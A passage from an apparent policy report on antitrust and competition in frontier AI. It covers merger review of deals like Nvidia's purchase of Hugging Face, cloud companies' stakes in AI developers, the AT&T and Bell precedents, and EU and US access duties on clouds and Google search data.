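The European Union looks at sales instead. Under its main test, the companies must have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have EU sales above €250 million. A second test lowers the EU figure to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in individual countries.

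A revenue test works badly for a start-up whose value lies in what it might become, though it makes sense for supermarkets, where a chain with few sales has few customers to lose. DeepMind had almost no sales when Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Nobody knows whether it would have become a separate frontier developer, since it would have needed someone else to pay for its computing power.

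### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models, according to Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026). Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. Even if all of that revenue came from the EU, it would fall short of the main revenue threshold for EU merger review. To reach the lower threshold of €100 million, Hugging Face would need to earn roughly three-quarters of its revenue in the EU.

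The price is high enough to meet the American threshold for merger review. The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. They may not lead to a lawsuit, and Nvidia still expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

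If Nvidia owned the site, it could use it to protect its chip business. Developers now download a model and run it on whatever chips they have. Nvidia could make every model easiest to run on its own chips, and a customer might then find AMD's chips too much trouble even if they were cheaper. Nvidia could also see early which models and rival chips were gaining users.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' chips and clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Such a promise offers little protection unless someone can enforce it. The FTC recently proposed stricter terms for an advertising merger, Publicis's purchase of the data company LiveRamp. Publicis would have to give rivals fair access to LiveRamp's services for five years, and an independent auditor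 would check compliance, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Competition Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Justice Department could seek similar terms for Hugging Face.

A recent European ruling might make it easier to block the deal altogether. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on Booking, the leading hotel-booking site, buying the flight-booking company Etraveli. The court accepted that Booking could use flights, where it was not dominant, to strengthen its dominance in hotels (Mondaq, *EU General Court Upholds First-Ever “Ecosystem” Merger Prohibition*). Nvidia could likewise use Hugging Face to strengthen its dominance in chips. But the court relied on specific features of hotel booking, including strong network effects, and Booking may appeal.

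Blocking the purchase would mostly help rival chip makers and companies that publish their models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models through their own services and the large clouds, so they hardly depend on Hugging Face for customers. The number of frontier developers would probably stay the same either way.

### The Run:ai case

The European Commission's power to review the Hugging Face deal may depend on a smaller purchase by Nvidia. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. Run:ai had so little revenue that the deal fell below both the European and the Italian thresholds.

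Italy's competition authority can "call in" a deal below its thresholds if it sees a concrete risk to competition. It called in this purchase, then asked the Commission to take over the case under Article 22 of the EU's merger law. The Commission agreed on 31 October 2024 and cleared the purchase that December.

EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* gives the European Commission's reasons for approving the deal. The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre graphics processors but had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make them work badly with rival software. It also found that customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 had wanted a longer investigation and regretted the decision in *European Commission: Refusal to probe AI merger threatens fair competition*.

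Nvidia won clearance but sued anyway, because it wants to limit the Commission's power over future deals. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) lists its two arguments:

- The Commission should not accept deals that a country has called in under loosely defined, discretionary powers. Nvidia relies on a 2024 judgment about Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, in which the EU's highest court said that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal itself.
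- Italy made its request too late.

Nine countries, including France, Italy and Spain, joined the case on the Commission's side, and the American lobby group Chamber of Progress joined on Nvidia's, according to *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025). The General Court heard the case in March 2026. As of the start of December, its ruling was due on 16 December.

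If Nvidia wins on its first argument, the Commission will probably be unable to review Hugging Face through a call-in like Italy's. If it wins only on the second, other countries can still use this route if they act faster. If the Commission wins, the route will stay open, but, as Norton Rose Fulbright points out, companies can't easily know in advance whether an authority will call in a small deal.

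National authorities can also penalize companies after a merger has closed. In October 2026 France fined two companies for a merger that had created a monopoly in medical waste treatment on the island of La Réunion, even though the deal fell below the reporting thresholds. The fines were one euro each, so they were mainly a warning. A later penalty is a poor substitute for stopping a merger, because by then the engineers may have left and the products may have changed.

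### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

A large company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it, by hiring the founders and best engineers and paying to license its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million.

Nvidia used the same method on a much larger scale in December 2025 with Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips. Nvidia disclosed that it paid $17 billion to hire some of Groq's staff and obtain a non-exclusive licence (Dubin, 2026, *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math*). Press reports put the total at $20 billion.

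American merger-reporting rules cover purchases of shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one usually doesn't, and neither does a job offer. So a company can spend over a hundred times the reporting threshold on non-exclusive licences and hiring without having to report a merger.

A deal that avoids merger reporting is still subject to the law. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the Justice Department has examined whether Nvidia offered bigger allocations of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that two former Groq shareholders have sued Groq's directors for handing over its technology and engineers without a shareholder vote. Their complaint is about the price they received,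 so winning would not increase competition.

European authorities have been more willing to call these deals mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had very few British users. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but had to drop the case when the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment.

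Even a strict authority would have trouble undoing such a deal, because it could cancel the licence but couldn't make engineers return to their old employer. A ban on selling start-ups to the largest buyers would also make some investors less willing to fund them, since investors back start-ups partly in the hope of selling them. This argument against a ban is weaker for the few start-ups that could reach the frontier, because losing one of them could remove a large part of the potential competition.

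### When a cloud company owns part of a developer

The FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report on the partnerships in January 2025. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

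For example, suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $3 billion of it on that company's cloud. If it costs the cloud company 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing, the true cost of its stake is:

$4 billion − $3 billion + $1.8 billion = $2.8 billion

An ordinary investor would pay the full $4 billion for the same stake, so cloud companies have a reason to invest in developers that others think too expensive. The arrangement also makes their cloud revenue look higher than it would be if they sold only to customers spending their own money.

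The staff report warned that a cloud company might reserve chips for its partner developer, leaving fewer for others. It also warned that contracts and custom software could make it costly for the developer to leave, and that the cloud company might learn secrets about the developer's technology and plans that it could use in its own products. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented from part of it.

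Sharma argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (2026) that authorities should make companies such as Microsoft unwind their stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, can use its technology until 2032 and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. A stake like this gives its owner less reason to compete with the developer. If Microsoft wins a customer that would have brought OpenAI $100 of profit, Microsoft loses about $27 through its shares.

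Sharma also cites emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In them, Microsoft's chief technology officer doubted that a breakthrough was near, but feared that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's and then share an innovation with Microsoft's competitors. The emails are good evidence that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business, but weaker evidence that it wanted to stop OpenAI from building better models, because better models also bring its cloud more business.

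British law can treat a minority stake as a merger if it gives the investor "material influence", meaning enough power to affect the company's strategy without controlling it. The Competition and Markets Authority looked at four AI partnerships and did not open a full merger investigation into any of them.

| Partnership | Decision | Why it fell outside merger control |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | The stake was too small to give material influence |
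| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had influence since 2019 but had not moved on to control |

The European Commission reached a similar result on OpenAI in 2024, because EU merger law applies only when an investor gains lasting control. These decisions were about whether merger law applied and didn't establish that the partnerships were harmless.

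The case for the partnerships is that they funded two of the three firms that have led the capabilities index. Amazon alone had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, more than three times what Anthropic spent on cloud computing that year. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, long before ChatGPT showed that people would pay for such a product. Without this money, Google might have faced much weaker competition.

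The ties have also loosened as the developers have grown. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft for nearly all its computing power, but both it and Anthropic now rent from several companies. A developer has the least bargaining power when it is small, and that is when it most needs a rich partner. Anthropic is now rich enough that it could probably do without new cloud investors. A ban on these stakes would therefore do more harm to small new developers than to Anthropic.

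A narrower rule seems better, one that lets cloud companies keep investing but makes them give up exclusive contracts, board seats and access to the developer's secrets. The American agencies may at least start to see more of these deals in advance. In March 2026 they asked for comments on whether to change the reporting exemptions for minority stakes, and they expect to decide on next steps by the end of the year, according to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026).

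### The break-up of AT&T

The largest modern break-up was that of AT&T, which until 1984 owned most of America's local telephone lines, the main long-distance network and the factories that made its equipment. MCI, a long-distance rival, needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. The Justice Department sued in 1974, accusing AT&T of using its local monopolies to hold back competitors, and the two sides settled in 1982.

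On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms. AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses and its research laboratories. The settlement barred the regional firms from long distance, so they had no reason to favour one long-distance company over another. It also required them to give every long-distance company connections as good as AT&T's. Before then, customers of AT&T's rival MCI had to dial many extra digits.

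AT&T then lost market share steadily, according to figures from the Federal Communications Commission.

| Year | AT&T's share of long-distance revenue | Its contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 90% | about 8,100 |
| 1990 | 65% | about 4,200 |
| 1996 | 48% | about 2,300 |
| 1999 | 40% | about 1,600 |

By 1996 the market was much more open but still concentrated. MCI had about 20 percent and Sprint about 10, which brings the index to at least 2,800.

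In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer compared the change in telecommunications patents after the break-up with the change in patents in other technologies, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that the break-up increased telecommunications patents by 19 percent, and that the increase came from companies outside the old AT&T group.

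This is some of the best evidence that a break-up can encourage new firms to innovate. It depends on the assumption that telecommunications would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison technologies. Optical fibre, digital switches and mobile phones were all spreading in the 1980s and could have raised patenting without a break-up. Patents also vary greatly in value.

The economist Robert Crandall has argued that most of the break-up's effect came from equal connections for rivals, which regulators could have required without splitting AT&T. He may be right about the connections, but without the split AT&T would have kept a strong reason to cheat, and regulators would have had to police it.

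Later mergers reduced the seven regional companies to three. SBC, one of the seven, bought three of the others as well as AT&T itself, whose name it took. Local and long-distance service were again under one owner across much of the country, although that owner now faced competition from mobile and cable companies.

### What a break-up would divide in AI

The nearest equivalent in AI would be to separate Google's cloud and chip business from Google DeepMind. The cloud business would no longer have a developer of its own to favour, which might help Anthropic and smaller firms that rent its chips. Google has so far supplied Anthropic on a very large scale, though, so such favouritism may be more a future risk than a current problem. DeepMind would lose funding from Google's advertising profits, and the number of frontier developers would stay the same.

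An authority could instead divide a developer. If it had split OpenAI into two equal parts at the end of 2025, each would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The HHI for the five American developers' compute would have fallen from about 2,220 to 1,815, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Unlike telephone lines, OpenAI's models can be copied, so each half could keep all of them and only the chips, people and cash would need to be divided.

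But each half would have had less compute than Anthropic or Meta, and half the money to buy more. In Sutton's model, if the market can pay for only five frontier developers, a sixth will eventually fail, merge or fall behind. The AT&T split avoided this problem because each regional company kept the income from a local monopoly.

Break-ups are also slow. AT&T's came just over nine years after the Justice Department sued. The department sued Google over internet search in 2020 and asked the court to make it sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had changed the market since the case began. By the time a government won a suit to break up an AI company, the models that were at the frontier when it sued would be long out of date.

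### Where enforcers see the danger

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, worries less about AI models than about chips, energy and construction, where a company with a monopoly could squeeze the AI developers that depend on it. He called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), and pointed to the almost weekly release of new models.

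The concentration figures support his view of chips, but his view of the developers is more open to question. Developers do release models frequently, but only three firms have traded the lead, and he declined to say whether four or five large developers were enough. He was also reassured by signs that competitive models are getting cheaper to build, though that mainly helps firms behind the frontier.

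Gail Slater, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust work, is more concerned about companies that operate at several stages of the chain. Bologa quotes her example of a dominant cloud company that favours its own AI products through lower prices, better access to compute or bundling. Ferguson's examples start with a monopoly in one input, but the company in Slater's example could use its cloud to win customers from independent developers without a monopoly in chips.

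Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has also brought cases at more than one stage. In December 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Meta's terms for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp and into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. But her approach to mergers may become more permissive. The Commission's draft merger guidelines give more weight to a merger's potential benefits, including innovation and investment, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. A company seeking greater scale in AI through acquisitions would cite those benefits.

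### Agreements to slow down together

People who fear a careless race between AI developers sometimes want the leaders to agree to slow down. Competition law makes this difficult, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product looks much like a cartel. Any developer may pause on its own, but it takes on legal risk if it makes the pause depend on a competitor's promise.

The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A professional society of engineers had defended a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price, saying that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry couldn't justify restricting competition by arguing that it was harmful.

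EU law specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development or investment, but it allows exceptions if customers get a fair share of the benefits. In 1999 the European Commission allowed Europe's washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, since buyers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

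An agreement to run the same safety tests before release would look more like the first case. A joint promise not to train a better model before a certain date would be much closer to the second, although the developers would say the product they were holding back was the dangerous one. Sharing information about a newly found danger carries less risk than either, provided the firms don't also share prices or release plans.

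Authorities haven't yet taken a clear position on whether AI firms may collaborate on safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Ribera, the EU antitrust chief, sees competition as a way to reduce the risk, as the title says, and she also raised the need to regulate AI companies. A government could also order a pause, which would largely avoid the cartel problem because the firms would be obeying a law.

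A slowdown could temporarily make the frontier less concentrated. If the leaders stopped for three months and Moonshot kept advancing at the frontier's usual pace, it would close about 3.5 points of its five-point gap on Epoch AI's index. It might gain less than that, because part of its progress probably comes from imitating the leaders.

A lasting limit on what each developer spends on training could have a larger effect. Spending would stop rising with the market, so the entry cost would behave like the fixed cost F in the formula N = √(S/F). A market with room for three firms would have room for six once sales had quadrupled. But until new firms arrived, the leaders would keep the money they saved on training, and a competition authority would suspect that this was their aim.

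## Rules that force access to clouds, data and patents

Robert Crandall's view that equal connections mattered more than the break-up of AT&T is, in effect, an argument for access duties. These duties leave a company intact but limit its ability to exclude rivals or lock in customers.

The effect of a duty to share depends on what the company has to share, who can have it, what they pay and who checks. A search company could comply with a badly written order and still remove all the unusual searches from its data, or charge a price no start-up can afford. If nobody outside the company can inspect its accounts, it could also exaggerate what the data cost to prepare.

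| Duty | What the company shares | Who can have it | Price | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents (US, 1956) | All its existing patents | Any applicant, with a few exceptions | Free | Justice Department and court |
| Cloud switching (EU, from 2025) | A customer's own data, and help with moving | Any cloud customer | At cost, then free from January 2027 | National authorities |
| Google search (US, 2025) | Page lists, click records and search results | Approved competitors | At cost for data, commercial rates for results | Expert committee, Justice Department and court |
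| Google search (EU, 2026) | Daily search records | Search engines and chatbots that search the web | Based on cost | European Commission, with outside auditors for the recipients |

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A service normally qualifies if its owner is very large and it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud providers sell mainly to businesses, so even the largest cloud services fall short of these numbers. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can still designate a cloud provider as a gatekeeper after an investigation.

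On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to do this for their clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure. Its reasons, given in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), are that both clouds have led the European market for years, seem to have invested far more than competitors, and are expensive for customers to leave. The Commission also found that businesses now often choose a cloud for its AI tools and partnerships, and that AWS and Azure keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts AWS's share of the European market at 30 percent and Azure's at 25 percent.

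*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to make a final decision that month. The Commission had not done so by the 30th, when CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that it would name both clouds gatekeepers within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply.

As gatekeepers, Amazon and Microsoft would not be allowed to favour their own products over rivals' on these clouds. They would have to make the clouds work with competing services and let customers move their data out. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeated breaches. CNA's sources expect further conditions but did not describe them.

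Another duty, which may matter more to frontier developers, bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business customers by using the private data they generate on its service. The FTC's staff warned that a cloud company might learn the secrets of a developer that rents its chips, and this rule addresses that problem, at least in Europe.

But none of these duties gives a developer a right to chips. The DMA requires fair and equal terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks, so Amazon could promise all its new chips to Anthropic and turn a start-up away. This might change, because the European Commission is also investigating whether the DMA's present duties suit clouds (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

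Amazon replies that European customers already have more choice and lower prices than ever, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation*. CNA's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* reports Microsoft's objection that the Commission is ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. Microsoft has a point about AI. Google is the only one of the three largest cloud companies to have trained a model that led the capabilities index, so it may have the strongest reason to favour its own AI developer.

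*Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decision could even strengthen AWS and Azure, because large companies can more easily afford to comply with complicated rules than small ones. This is unconvincing for the DMA, whose cloud duties would apply only to Amazon and Microsoft. CSIS's stronger argument is that if Amazon and Microsoft built less in Europe, local companies might not be able to fill the gap. European cloud companies' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and stayed there until 2025.

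### The right to leave a cloud

Another EU law, the Data Act, already gives the customers of every cloud a right to switch. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025:

- A cloud company can't demand more than two months' notice.
- After that it normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unworkable.
- It can charge only what the move costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the move at all.

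Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched clouds each year. No one has yet reliably measured whether the Data Act has changed this in the EU, and the act's full ban on switching charges has not started. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because in early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for moving their data. They probably did this partly because they knew the law was coming.

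These charges were never a serious obstacle for a frontier developer. The 15 trillion tokens of public web text take up roughly 60 terabytes, and moving all of it to another cloud would cost about $5,400 at nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price. A hospital group with five petabytes of scans would pay $250,000 even at a bulk price of five cents, so it has much more to gain.

Software and contracts tie a developer to a cloud provider more than data do. Code written for Amazon's Trainium chips has to be rewritten to run on Nvidia's, and the Data Act doesn't require Amazon to rewrite it. The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a developer that has committed to ten years of computing can't use it to avoid paying.

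### Google's search data in the United States

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. Instead of making Google sell Chrome, the judge, Amit Mehta, ordered it to help its rivals. Google must provide them with:

- A list of the web pages in its index, with the dates it added or updated them and a spam score for each. Rivals get this only once, according to FindLaw.
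- Records of how people use its search results, such as what they click on. The order caps the number of releases.
- Search results and text advertisements that a rival can show to its own users for up to five years while it improves its own search engine.

A rival can use the list to find the useful pages but still has to copy and store them. Google keeps its algorithms and trained models, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains. Mehta also refused to make Google share advertising data, because the governments that sued had not shown how this would increase competition.

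AI developers can benefit too. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta reasons that chatbots have become a threat to search engines and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance from search to chatbots. The opinion covers AI products that have answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information as one of their main functions, which includes ChatGPT but not a program that only edits photographs.

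A company must also qualify as a competitor. It has to keep the data secure, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that it plans to invest and compete with Google. Google wanted companies to prove all this again every year, in case one took the data and dropped its plans. The Justice Department called that unnecessary red tape, but Mehta agreed with Google. He expects Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. A start-up would have to do more to prove it still intends to compete, although he doubts this would be very burdensome.

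Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that nearly a year after the final judgment, Google and the government were still preparing to carry out the order, and that Mehta said he was worried about the delay.

AI companies may also get less than they hoped for. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that a committee of technical experts told the judge in November that Google could supply search results to these companies while blocking "grounding", the use of search results as a basis for a model's answers. A chatbot could then presumably show Google's links but not use them to write its answer, which is the main reason it needs them.

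Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling and filed its last brief on 19 October (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

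### The same data in Europe

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data under the DMA. Chatbots that search the web are eligible to receive it (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The order is more generous than the American one because recipients get new records every day for five years at cost-based prices.

Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that the Commission rejected a filter that Google wanted on privacy grounds, which would have removed more than 90 percent of distinct searches from the data. The filter could have made the data much less useful to a small search engine, which sees plenty of searches for "weather" but very few about a rare engine fault, and so most needs data on the unusual ones. Unusual searches are also the most likely to identify someone, for example when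 a person searches for their own name together with an illness.

Google is due to start sharing search data in January 2027. It has challenged the order in the EU's General Court and asked for a suspension in the meantime, according to Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals*.

DuckDuckGo complains that outside auditors will check the companies that receive Google's search data but not the figures Google reports for its own costs and filtering (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo is not neutral, because it wants the data to be cheap. But a price based on cost can't be fair if the seller alone determines the cost.

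### AI assistants on phones, in messaging and in office software

A developer with an excellent model still has to reach customers. Companies that control phones, messaging services and office programs can put their own AI assistant in front of people who would otherwise have to look for one. Competition lawyers call it bundling when a company supplies two products together and makes it hard to get one without the other.

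The American judgment stops Google from requiring phone companies to install Gemini to get its other apps or payments. Each company can choose a different default assistant for every device, and for each way of opening an assistant on it. But Google can still pay to be the default. In 2022 it paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, and few AI developers could match an offer of that size. A group of American states is therefore asking the appeals court to ban such payments, according to *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026).

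In Europe, Google must also give rival assistants equal access to features on its Android phones, according to MediaPost's *Google Ordered By EU Commission To Share Anonymized Search Data* (2026). By July 2027, users should be able to call up a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi. AI agents are useful because they can do things in other apps. Without this rule, a rival's assistant might only be able to answer questions.

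In messaging, the main dispute is over WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed the service's terms to bar rival general-purpose AI assistants from January 2026. Italy ordered Meta to suspend the change, and in February 2026 the Commission said it intended to do the same. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, reportedly between 5 and 13 euro cents a message. A high enough fee can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban. If an assistant sends one user 20 messages a day, even the lower fee comes to €30 a month, more than a standard ChatGPT subscription.

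Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. The closest precedent for separating Copilot from these programs is Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell its office programs without Teams at a lower price and to make them work better with Teams' competitors. A similar rule could apply to Copilot. Australia's competition authority instead used consumer law to sue Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it led 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to pay more for a plan with Copilot or cancel, when a cheaper plan without it was available.

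Access to users helps any developer whose product people would choose if they saw it. It helps OpenAI and Anthropic most because they have leading models but don't own a phone operating system or an office suite. Access could keep them at the frontier by making it harder for Google and Microsoft to take their revenue.

### The decree that opened Bell's patents

A 1956 settlement that required AT&T to share its patents provides some of the best evidence that sharing can increase innovation. The Justice Department had sued AT&T, then known as the Bell System, in 1949 to make it give up its equipment maker, Western Electric. Under the settlement, Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. It also had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

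In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Schnitzer and two colleagues measured how much other companies built on these patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with patents of the same age and technology that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. The study of the 1984 break-up used the same difference-in-differences method.

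Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent in the first five years compared with the other group. Small and young companies accounted for much of the increase.

In telecommunications, however, the decree had no measurable effect. Bell's telephone companies served most of the country and bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric. A rival could use Bell's patents to make a better switch but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Watzinger and his colleagues conclude that free licences work only if the patent owner can't shut rivals out of the market for the product.

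Some of the 17 percent may have another cause. The decree kept Bell out of other industries, so young electronics companies no longer had to fear it as a competitor, and that alone could have encouraged them to invent more. Citations are also only a rough guide to the value of the new inventions.

AI developers rely more on secrecy than on patents, so a decree like the 1956 Bell decree would do less for their rivals. A published patent already explains the invention, so Bell's rivals needed only permission to use it, whereas a new AI developer usually lacks the knowledge itself. A modern decree would have to make the leading developers reveal how they train their models. Even then, a newcomer without chips would struggle to compete, much as telephone-equipment makers did after the Bell decree.

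### Whether access makes a frontier model cheaper to train

The search orders mainly provide what Gans calls input data, which help a finished model answer a particular question. The orders should improve search-based chatbots and give people more of them to choose from. Click records could also help train a system to pick out useful pages, but they don't replace the computing power that a frontier training run needs.

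Cloud rules could lower the price of computing if they made Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete harder. But in Sutton's model, a saving that every developer gets doesn't change the number of firms. If prices fell by 10 percent, for example, large and small developers could all buy about 11 percent more computing power with the same budget. While chips are scarce, prices may not fall at all, because the shortage keeps them high even when customers can switch providers easily.

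Requiring chip owners to rent some of their chips out would have a more direct effect. At the end of 2025, the five largest owners had computing power equal to roughly 11 million Nvidia H100 chips. Reserving 5 percent of it for developers outside the leading group would free the equivalent of about 570,000 H100s, nearly as much as SpaceXAI was using at the time. One developer could attempt a frontier model with that much, but if fifty developers shared it equally, each would get the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s, which is useful for research but far too little to compete with OpenAI.

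A regulator would therefore have to choose very few firms to get access, set the price they pay and take chips away from existing customers while supply is short. American courts would be reluctant to do this. In a 2004 case about Verizon's local telephone network, the Supreme Court warned courts not to order a company to deal with its rivals on terms that the courts can't properly supervise.

In Sutton's model, an access duty is most likely to make room for another leading developer if it speeds up imitation, as a duty to reveal training methods would. The two search orders and the cloud rules don't require this disclosure.

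### Whether sharing weakens the reason to invest

The main objection to access duties is that they can discourage investment, because companies invest expecting to keep the benefits. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would earn its owner $12 billion over its life. If having to rent half of it to rivals at a low price cut those earnings to $9 billion, the company wouldn't build it, and rivals would have nothing to rent. In the Verizon case, the Supreme Court added that sharing can also discourage rivals from building their own facilities. Economists disagreed about whether cheap leasing of telephone lines reduced investment in the same way.

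The harm from forced sharing depends on what a company has to share. Google records clicks to improve its own search engine, and would keep doing so even if it had to sell copies of that data. Bell had already made the inventions that the 1956 decree covered, and the decree let it charge reasonable royalties on later ones. But a government can't easily repeat such a decree, because companies that expect to lose their patents may do less research or keep more of it secret.

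Competition can also push the original inventor to work harder. During and after the First World War, the United States licensed German-owned patents to American companies. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser found in 2017 that German inventors then patented about 28 percent more in the affected fields. But those patents covered a foreign market during a war, so German companies might have reacted differently to losing exclusive rights at home.

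For clouds, CSIS cites a survey in which 74 percent of firms called inconsistent regulation a barrier to expanding in the EU. That is some evidence that overlapping rules discourage expansion, but the survey wasn't about rules that force sharing. Amazon raised its worldwide spending plan by $20 billion this year while the Commission was investigating the company, but this doesn't show that regulation leaves investment in Europe unaffected, because the extra money could be going elsewhere.

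The objection is strongest against making a developer share its newest model. Leading models are soon overtaken, so a developer whose rivals received a copy on the first day would have little chance to earn back the cost of training. Delaying access by a year would protect most of the developer's revenue, but by then the model would be well behind the frontier and much more useful to firms selling cheap AI than to a firm trying to build the leading model.

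## Publicly funded computing power

A government can pay for computing power and decide who uses it, instead of making private companies share their chips. It can give researchers free time on a supercomputer, make computing cheaper for firms, or support one team in training a model. Several countries do more than one of these.

| Design | Example | Who decides | Who qualifies | How long | What happens to the results |
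|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time for researchers | Britain's open access call | Applicants score one another, then officials choose | British researchers, firms and public bodies | 6 or 12 months | Academics usually publish them, firms usually keep them |
| Cheaper computing for firms | IndiaAI Mission | Officials, with extra checks on large requests | Start-ups, small firms, researchers and public agencies | Often short | The user usually keeps them |
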